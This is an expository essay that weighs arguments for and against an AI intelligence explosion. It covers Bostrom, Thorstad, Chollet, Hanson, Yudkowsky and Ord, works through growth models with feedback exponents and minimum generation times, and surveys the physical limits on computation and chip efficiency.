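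The ratio gives no reason to prefer the top row, so Bostrom looks to history. He supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years) combined with advances in software. Going from 200 to 400 would then take no more work than going from 100 to 200, so each point would take half as much. Thorstad objects that research effort on chips rose enormously instead of staying constant, and that a doubling of chip capacity is not a doubling of intelligence. Both corrections are right, and they remove the support that Moore's law seemed to give, but they have little bearing on the software advances that Bostrom also mentioned.

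Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve, for example by simulating its neurons in less detail. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason for the improvements to continue, and Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns before long. Bostrom also suggests that a system could gain a lot by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is hasty, because no person has read more than a tiny part of the library. Thorstad's objection is stronger against Bostrom's suggestion that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap. Such a leap is possible, but without evidence the suggestion only restates the hope behind the hypothesis.

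Thorstad argues that Bostrom does not prove that effort stays high and recalcitrance low while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers' comparison between Turing and an average person. The comparison samples a single, favourable point, because nobody had yet used up the easy ideas in computing. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

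### Whether copies add up

In the table, the amount of research depends only on how able one system is, but software can also be copied. Suppose the advance from level 100 to level 200 also halves the compute each copy needs, so that twice as many copies run on the same chips. Research then rises fourfold, to 400 researcher-years a year. Even if each point now takes 40 researcher-years, twice as many as before, the system gains ten points a year and growth holds steady at 5%. If each point takes only 30, growth rises to almost 7%.

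This works only if copies add to research the way new colleagues would. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, replies to Thorstad and other sceptics. It assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A reader objected online that two copies of one system are not like two new employees, who bring different training and ideas.

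One author answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate at will. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a laboratory that hires more people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few Avas would help about as much as expected, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots.

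The disagreement is about very large numbers of copies, which a software explosion would involve. If doubling the copies in the example raised research by only 40%, the total would be 280 researcher-years instead of 400. If each point took 40 researcher-years, growth would fall to 3.5%. Nobody in the exchange had measurements of how much total research increases as many copies are added.

### Chollet on environment, body and culture

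In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's main points. Chollet holds that people are currently limited by their environment, not their brains, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, and no single mind could undergo an intelligence explosion.

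The argument from the body is the weakest part. Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), says the brain has built-in conceptions of hands that grab and eyes that follow objects, and that human intelligence needs these conceptions to take control of the body. This may well be true of infants, but it gives no reason to think writing a program requires a body.

Chollet's argument about the environment is more serious, since a brilliant chemist without a laboratory discovers very little. But an AI researcher's environment consists mostly of code, data, test results and computers. AI systems can directly change all of these except the computers, so in software Chollet's bottleneck is largely a shortage of compute.

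Chollet's point about culture is a stronger objection to a lone genius machine than to a group. A population of AI systems can read what people have written, divide up the work and keep records for its successors. Chollet could answer that civilisation already does this without an intelligence explosion. According to Mind Matters, he expects intelligence to keep increasing with civilisation and AI, but linearly, as he thinks scientific achievement does.

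Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower for reshaping one's environment. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked magical in 1517. The chimpanzee comparison counts against Chollet, since it suggests that differences between brains can matter a great deal. The comparison with 1517 supports Chollet more than Yudkowsky, because the changes over those five centuries came from culture, while human brains hardly changed.

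Yudkowsky gave a better reply in a 2013 paper. People have reinvested their discoveries in farming, science and computers, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI system could reinvest in all of these. So even if science has progressed linearly, it did so in a civilisation that could not upgrade its thinkers. This weakens the inference from past science to self-improving AI, though it doesn't show that upgrading the thinkers would cause an explosion.

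### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the return on reinvestment

The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that one mind could pull far ahead of the rest, but for a different reason. He and Yudkowsky argued the point at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky's paper sketches Hanson's view but warns that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this sketch, progress comes from many agents making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds, which has produced roughly exponential growth for decades. No one agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and a machine as able as a human would not change that. AI systems would take over a growing share of the work, and the economy would move gradually to a higher growth rate.

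This is an objection to a sudden, local explosion, not a prediction of slow change. Hanson forecast that a world economy with such machines would double in a month to a year, whereas doubling at 3% annual growth takes more than twenty years. His model assumes that capital can be freely converted into computers that do skilled work, so it doesn't apply to a fixed stock of chips.

In the software case, the objection depends on how many of the small contributions come from one place. If a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, one company could have as many contributors as an entire economy. The explosion could then be local even if Hanson is right that progress comes from many small contributions.

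Yudkowsky thinks the dispute depends on how much a system gains by improving itself, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He borrows the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Yudkowsky names both cases and gives the best argument he can find for each.

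If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Gains might rise only with the logarithm of effort, so 1,000 units of work would bring a gain of about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting that gain would raise the total to about 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. Returns this low would prevent an explosion, whether in one system or a million.

Hanson's position is "intelligence combustion", with k slightly above 1. Yudkowsky appeals to human evolution to support an "explosion", with k well above 1. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so, he argues, better brains did not require exponentially more selection. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and it has the fault Thorstad found in Chalmers' example. It covers only one stretch of the curve, below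 the human level, and the improvements came from natural selection, which did not itself become more intelligent.

The physics also shows why delays matter. In the first self-sustaining human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Without that dependence, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky's fast scenario similarly requires an AI system that can reinvest its gains immediately, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He does not claim that minds behave like uranium, and he does not estimate k for AI. Twelve years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considered his idea of returns on reinvestment and concluded that returns in software might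 be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Retreat to a weaker claim

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the hypothesis partly by distinguishing a strong version from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying. Similarly, according to the abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

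Thorstad would not accept that the weaker claim is nearly as worrying. Slower growth gives rival projects time to compete and people time to react. Machines with less extreme powers may also be unable to do the kind of damage Bostrom feared, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how such machines would cause it. These objections concern what people infer from an explosion, and a rapid but limited rise could still happen.

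A hundredfold rise could be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that super-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. If the shortest possible generation were one week, the 49 generations of 10% gains needed for that rise would still take less than a year.

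## The mathematics of self-reinforcing growth

Bostrom's ratio becomes a precise equation once somebody specifies how a system's rate of improvement depends on the ability it already has. The usual choice is to raise ability to a power:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate of progress, k is a constant, and p is the feedback exponent. Doubling capability doubles the rate of progress if p = 1, quadruples it if p = 2, and leaves it unchanged if p = 0. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so capability initially grows at 10% a year in every column.

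| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 | infinite |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 | |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite | |

When p is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with capability, so growth is hyperbolic and capability becomes infinite at a fixed date.

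That date can be a long way off. If growth starts at a rate g, capability becomes infinite after 1/(g(p − 1)) years, rearranging a formula in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025). Starting from 10% a year, this takes 10 years for p = 2 but 1,000 years for p = 1.01. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) found that lowering the exponent towards 1 postpones the singularity but never removes it. Proving that p is above 1 therefore would not show that dramatic growth is near.

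### From research to the feedback exponent

Economists have a model of research that gives p a meaning. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work and the difficulty of coordination. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent β accounts for easy ideas running out, the effect that Thorstad compared to fishing. If β is 0.5, then each time technology doubles, the percentage growth rate from the same researchers falls to 0.71 times its previous value.

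With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population.

AI researchers change the result because better software increases their number. Let A be software efficiency and C the stock of compute, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then

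L = C × A

Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

When the stock of chips is fixed, δC^λ is constant, so this equation has the same form as the first, with p = 1 + λ − β.

Studies of research usually report a different number, r = λ/β, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) characterise in *Estimating Idea Production* as a ratio of growth rates. Suppose research input (L) and technology (A) both grow exponentially. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β, so it can stay constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. A then doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. Cumulative research doubles at the same pace as L, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

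Because p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1) and β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is. Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r is above 1, doubling research input more than doubles efficiency, so the workforce grows faster than research difficulty and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, difficulty grows faster and progress slows.

A small difference in λ can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, as two invented cases show. In the first, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the increased difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.71, so growth becomes 1.07 times as fast. In the second, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8 and p is 0.9. The larger workforce then multiplies the growth rate by only 1.32, and growth slows to 0.93 times its earlier rate.

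Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* derives the general rule for a slightly more detailed model. In the simple version here, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which is 0.93 times in the first case and 1.07 times in the second. The table gives the total time needed, in multiples of the first doubling time.

| Doublings | Rise in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
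|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| No end | infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

The first case diverges because its doubling times form a geometric series, 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + …, which adds up to about 15 times the first doubling time. But the first thousandfold rise takes less than twice as long in the second case as in the first. If the first doubling took three months, the rise would take just under two years in the first case and about three and a half years in the second. For such a rise, the length of the first doubling can matter more than whether r is above or below 1. This is useful because estimates of r for software, such as those of Erdil and colleagues, tend to be too uncertain to show which it is.

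The threshold also depends on what the loop contains. Forethought counts compute for experiments as a second research input, which cannot grow when the stock of chips is fixed. If labour makes up half of the research input in this model, the first case's effective λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Including investment in the loop lowers the threshold. Erdil and colleagues analyse an example economy in which output pays for more capital and capital drives research. Growth in that economy can be hyperbolic even with r below 1. A software-only explosion can't grow this way, because the capital it would need is more chips.

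Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected a single large machine with n times the capacity to produce much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything in detail, whereas human scientists have to communicate in words. That would put λ above 1, and then even a β of 1 would not prevent an explosion. He offered no measurements, and copies of an AI system working separately would not have this advantage.

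In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that this model describes a "labour explosion", since AI researchers become more numerous or faster but no more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that any model of this kind implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore tracks both the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform and the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Its objection also weakens Ord's lower bound, which relies on extra copies being as useful as λ implies.

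### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power. He replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A), which is positive at every level, and works out how long capability takes to reach infinity. A small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and adding up all the small gains gives

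t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

Suppose capability, A, grows at the rate f(A). Growth is singular if A would reach infinity in a finite time, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(A) is A² and capability starts at 1, this takes 1 unit of time. If f(A) is A, every doubling takes the same time and A must double infinitely many times, so the total time is infinite.

Some functions fall between these two. Ord's main example is A log A, where log A is the natural logarithm, which rises without limit but slowly (it is about 14 when A is a million). The percentage growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. Yet the total time needed to reach infinite capability is still infinite, so capability is finite at every date. Starting from 2.7, it reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 ×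 10²³ after four. Moravec found the same behaviour in a nearly identical equation in 2003, and noticed that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity.

Growth of this kind could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Ord admits that the conditions are narrow, since any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate work, could easily bring growth back below this range. If progress were continuous, he says, this possibility would matter very little.

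### The time each loop takes

Progress is not continuous, but the equations so far all assume that an improvement contributes to research the instant it exists. In the p = 2 column of the first table, capability passes one million about five minutes before the end of the tenth year, doubles in the next two and a half minutes, and doubles again in half that time. No developer could build, test and deploy a successor at that pace.

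Improvements may arrive in steps rather than continuously. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Suppose each trip round the loop takes one unit of time and adds f(A) to capability, A. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit. The stepwise version has only reached 2 by then, and it continues to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time, whatever f is, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite sum.

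Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many trips round the loop in a finite time. Ord's theorem states the exact conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive trips. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

Capability can grow without limit before a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains do not. Only finitely many generations fit in before any date if their times have no finite total, and capability stays below a fixed limit, however many generations there are, if the gains have a finite total.

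A large margin on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. Suppose that the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. It takes more than 12,000 trips to use up ten years. Even if every trip multiplied capability by 2 to the power of its current value, capability would never become infinite. Suppose instead that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability. Both conditions then hold, and capability becomes infinite after about 101 years.

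The four-year speed explosion, which Ord uses as a simplified version of Solomonoff's argument, easily meets both conditions. Speed doubles on every trip, and the waits of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to a finite total of four years.

Solomonoff's own equations were more gradual. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that people spent money at a constant rate on machines that joined the human computer scientists. When the machines matched the humans in number, the halving time would fall to two years. If one year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to all the human computer scientists, capability became infinite after about 4½ years. At a tenth of that spending it took 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21½. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying, so he settled for a hundredfold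 growth in the scientific community over the 11 years.

A singularity can occur even if speed does not double with each generation. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. He then weakened this assumption because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. A singularity still occurred when computing power rose with the square of knowledge, but not when it rose in direct proportion. Solomonoff's series shows the same contrast. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the waits are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and so on, and have no finite total.

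All of these singularities disappear if there is a minimum generation time. The table shows the speed relative to the start when a minimum is applied to the series of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months. Speed doubles with each generation.

| Years | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Minimum of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
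| 5 | | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 32 |

Once trips cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year in the middle column and twofold a year in the last. If each trip brought a larger percentage gain than the one before, growth could stay super-exponential, but it still could not reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord thinks a minimum loop time is very likely. Some loops in AI development take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the program that organises its own work. But that changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Loops that change more, such as finding a better way to train the next model, take months. AI systems might greatly shorten each loop without bringing its duration close to zero.

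In a variant of its model, Forethought accounts for training time by assuming that whenever the pace of progress doubles, developers use one doubling of software efficiency to halve the length of training instead of improving capability. With r = 1.2, the pace would then double after every 11 doublings of efficiency instead of every 10, and the model would diverge after about 16 times the length of the first doubling instead of 15. Forethought found that the change made little difference to its results. But the variant assumes that developers can keep halving the length of training for as long as progress accelerates, which a minimum generation time rules out.

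How soon the minimum matters depends on how it compares with the doubling time. In the r = 1.2 case, suppose the first doubling takes a year and no generation can take less than three months. The doubling time falls to three months only after 20 doublings, a millionfold rise, so the continuous equation is a reasonable guide until then. If the first doubling takes three months, the equation is unreliable from the start.

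On some definitions, the minimum rules out an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines one as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI systems that can speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. Even so, Ord warns that AI research could reach dangerous speeds with no change in the shape of the curve. If AI made progress uniformly ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances, even if r were not above 1.

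If each trip around the feedback loop brings a fixed percentage gain, he expects progress to go through several phases. It begins as exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can shrink no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, and it finally flattens out as capability approaches some ceiling. Jones's equation has no such ceiling. Even with r = 0.8, software efficiency eventually exceeds any given level, so anyone who expects a limit has to add one to the model.

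### What the scale can distort

These equations treat capability as a number, which requires people to choose a scale. Progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. If capability A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its growth is super-exponential, but log A grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of log A grows linearly. A claim that AI progress is "accelerating" or "super-exponential" therefore means little without an explanation of why the chosen scale is the right one.

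Erdil and colleagues suggest a test for choosing the scale in Jones's equation, which is that exponentially growing research input should eventually produce exponentially growing output. The choice affects r. Measuring the square of software efficiency would give twice as many doublings for the same research, so an r of 0.6 would become 1.2. The threshold for acceleration would also double, from 1 to 2, so the change of scale would not make acceleration any more likely. Forethought measures A in units of research labour, so that doubling A is worth the same as doubling the number of AI researchers. It uses these units because the threshold is 1 only when A is measured this way.

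Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale used to measure it. If A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does, and if one of them has a singularity, the other always does too.

Dissimilar measures of the same progress can give completely different growth curves. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. It fails once in 10 tasks at first, once in 20 after five years, once in 100 after nine, and not at all after ten. The average number of tasks between failures has followed a hyperbola to infinity (the p = 2 curve again), while the success rate has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%. Nothing extraordinary has happened to the system's ability. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls such an infinity a coordinate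 singularity, one that exists only because of the choice of measure.

He thinks a popular measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR, rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system was perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test. The system could still be worse than people at learning from experience or at original thinking, and other systems could be far better at harder tasks.

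Most models of a software explosion track software efficiency, which may have the same problem. An AI system with unlimited effective compute could solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would necessarily be good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks with checkable answers. AI might therefore still not match some human abilities, even after a completed explosion in efficiency.

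### What a finite record can establish

Super-exponential growth need not be hyperbolic. Suppose that capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points. Capability would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would rise about three-trillion-fold in two years but never reach a singularity. Many readers of the economic models would conclude from the first three months that growth was hyperbolic, because in those models any super-exponential growth is.

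Ord points out that the blow-up condition concerns the whole climb to infinity, while any record covers only part of it. A process could follow the p = 2 curve up to a level of one million and then grow exponentially. For all but the last five minutes of ten years, nobody could distinguish it from one that was about to become infinite. Conversely, a process that shows diminishing returns for years could accelerate later. Measuring r above 1 over some range is evidence that acceleration will continue, but that conclusion follows only if Jones's equation, or something close to it, also holds outside that range.

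Measurement error makes this worse near the boundary. Five years into the first table, the columns for p = 0.5 and p = 1.5 differ by only about 14%, although growth at p = 0.5 always stays slower than exponential and the p = 1.5 column becomes infinite fifteen years later. Noise in a measure of AI capability could easily hide a gap of that size. Generation times are easier to observe because a developer can record when each training run starts and ends. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

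## Physical limits on computation

Jones's equation has no ceiling, but the computers that would have to do the research face several physical limits. Programs and proofs are information, and they do nothing until a machine runs them. The machine stores each bit as the state of some object, such as the charge on a transistor or the direction of a tiny magnet. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes information as "necessarily carried by physical systems". Running a program changes those states, which takes energy and time.

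### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. *The physics of forgetting* derives the amount from a box that contains a single gas molecule. A partition divides the box in half, and the side the molecule is on stores one bit. To erase the bit, remove the partition and slowly push the molecule into the left half with a piston, whichever side it started on. A one-molecule gas has pressure kT/V, where T is the temperature, V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The work needed to halve the volume at constant temperature is

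W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, taken from half the volume to the full volume = kT ln 2

All of this work ends up as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's prediction about the heat released by erasing a bit, using a microscopic particle that could rest in either of two positions. The average heat fell to the predicted value only when they erased the bit slowly.

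Landauer's limit, a minimum of kT ln 2 of heat per bit, applies to erasing information, not to computation in general. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the operation NOT only swaps 0 and 1, so it loses no information and need not produce heat, whereas AND loses information because several different inputs give the same output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations alone can carry out any computation, so a calculation has no minimum heat output. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge without erasing known information gave off much less than kT ln 2. In practice, even a reversible computer makes errors, and erasing them produces heat.

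Some physicists dispute Landauer's principle. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) lists their objections, including a scheme that erases information using angular momentum instead of energy. Such loopholes would allow more computation than the principle does.

### Speed, storage and distance

An operation is complete only when the system reaches a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the previous one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes at least h/(4E) seconds, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest level, in joules.

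*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. Let pₙ be the system's probability of having energy Eₙ, and let ħ stand for h/2π. The overlap between the state at time t and the original state is a complex number whose real part is the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ). Since cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for every x from zero upwards,

real part ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part

The two states are fully distinguishable when their overlap is zero, so its real and imaginary parts must both be zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or t ≥ h/(4E).

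One joule therefore supports at most 6 × 10³³ operations a second. The machine can reuse this energy, unlike the heat it gives off under Landauer's principle. Few systems reach the limit exactly. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system never reaches it if noise gives the system some chance of being in each of its possible states.

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on storage. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) writes it as

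S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

Here S is entropy, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is the system's total energy, including its mass, and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts entropy into bits and gives a limit of 2.9 × 10²⁶ bits per joule per metre of radius. A kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

The exact form of the bound is disputed. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) shows that simple definitions of energy and entropy lead to violations, while Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2008) answers several supposed counterexamples. Casini's version, which physicists widely accept as proven, uses more careful definitions. Computers are so far from the bound that the dispute makes no practical difference to them.

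The speed of light sets a minimum delay on communication. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that the NVIDIA H100, an AI chip released in 2022, completes 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. A message between data centres 3,000 kilometres apart takes at least a hundredth of a second, or about 18 million cycles. This delay matters little when the two sites can work separately, but a great deal when each step needs the result of the one before.

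### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop with a volume of one litre. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not change the total, because twice as many processors would each run half as fast. He estimated its memory at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. This is far below Bekenstein's bound because it is the amount that ordinary radiation could store in that volume.

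Nobody could build this machine. To reach full speed, it would have to convert all its matter into energy. Its memory would then resemble a thermonuclear explosion at about 600 million kelvin, and its operators would need complete control over that plasma. It could make no more than one error in every ten billion operations, and even at that rate, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun.

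Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would need at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts under Landauer's limit, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible. Lloyd also calculated that reading and rewriting a memory of 10²³ bits through a single channel, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

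The table compares these ceilings with an H100 and a human brain, with rates rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| System | Power | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 700 W | 10¹⁵ (16-bit arithmetic) | Ho and colleagues |
| Human brain | about 20 W | no agreed figure | textbook estimate of power |
| Landauer limit at the brain's power | 20 W | 10²² (bit erasures) | kT ln 2 at body temperature |
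| Landauer limit at the H100's power | 700 W | 10²³ (bit erasures) | kT ln 2 at 300 K |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter | depends on reversibility | 10⁴⁰ | Lloyd |
| 1 kg converted entirely to energy | 4 × 10²⁶ W to remove errors | 10⁵¹ | Lloyd |

Each 16-bit operation on an H100 uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Part of this gap exists because one multiplication involves many bits. But even if each operation had to erase 5,000 bits, the chip would still use almost 50,000 times the minimum. NVIDIA has released faster chips since 2022, but an improvement of a few times matters little when the gap is this large.

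The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics does not require human-level thought to use much energy. A gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could supply 50 million brains. Silicon chips, however, may not be able to match the brain's efficiency.

### How efficient silicon can become

Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling on the energy efficiency of conventional chips. These chips discard the energy stored in a transistor whenever it switches, so Landauer's limit applies to them. A transistor running near that limit would be unreliable, because heat would flip it at random. The estimate therefore assumes that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. It also assumes that each operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.

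Wires may matter more than transistors for energy use. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation on existing hardware uses about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each). Sending one bit across the chip uses about 600, and fetching one from external memory uses about 5,000. Their paper models the energy lost in wires from their length, number, voltage and capacitance.

The paper's best estimate of the ceiling is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, based on values drawn at random from the plausible range for each quantity. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so a ceiling of 40 or 1,000 times would not be surprising. The ranges depend partly on judgement, and the limit applies only to conventional designs, which excludes reversible circuits, optical connections and other alternatives.

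The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take around 21 years. AI systems might shorten that time, but a software-only explosion could not use the new chips.

### Moving data during training

Developers train a large AI model on many thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a training run can get before this communication slows it down. To finish a larger run in the same time, developers have to divide the work among more chips, so each chip does less arithmetic for every piece of data it has to move.

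The model assumes that a training run lasts three months. H100s begin to lose substantial time in runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run up to 2024. Runs above about 2 × 10³¹ operations are impossible, however many chips the developer has.

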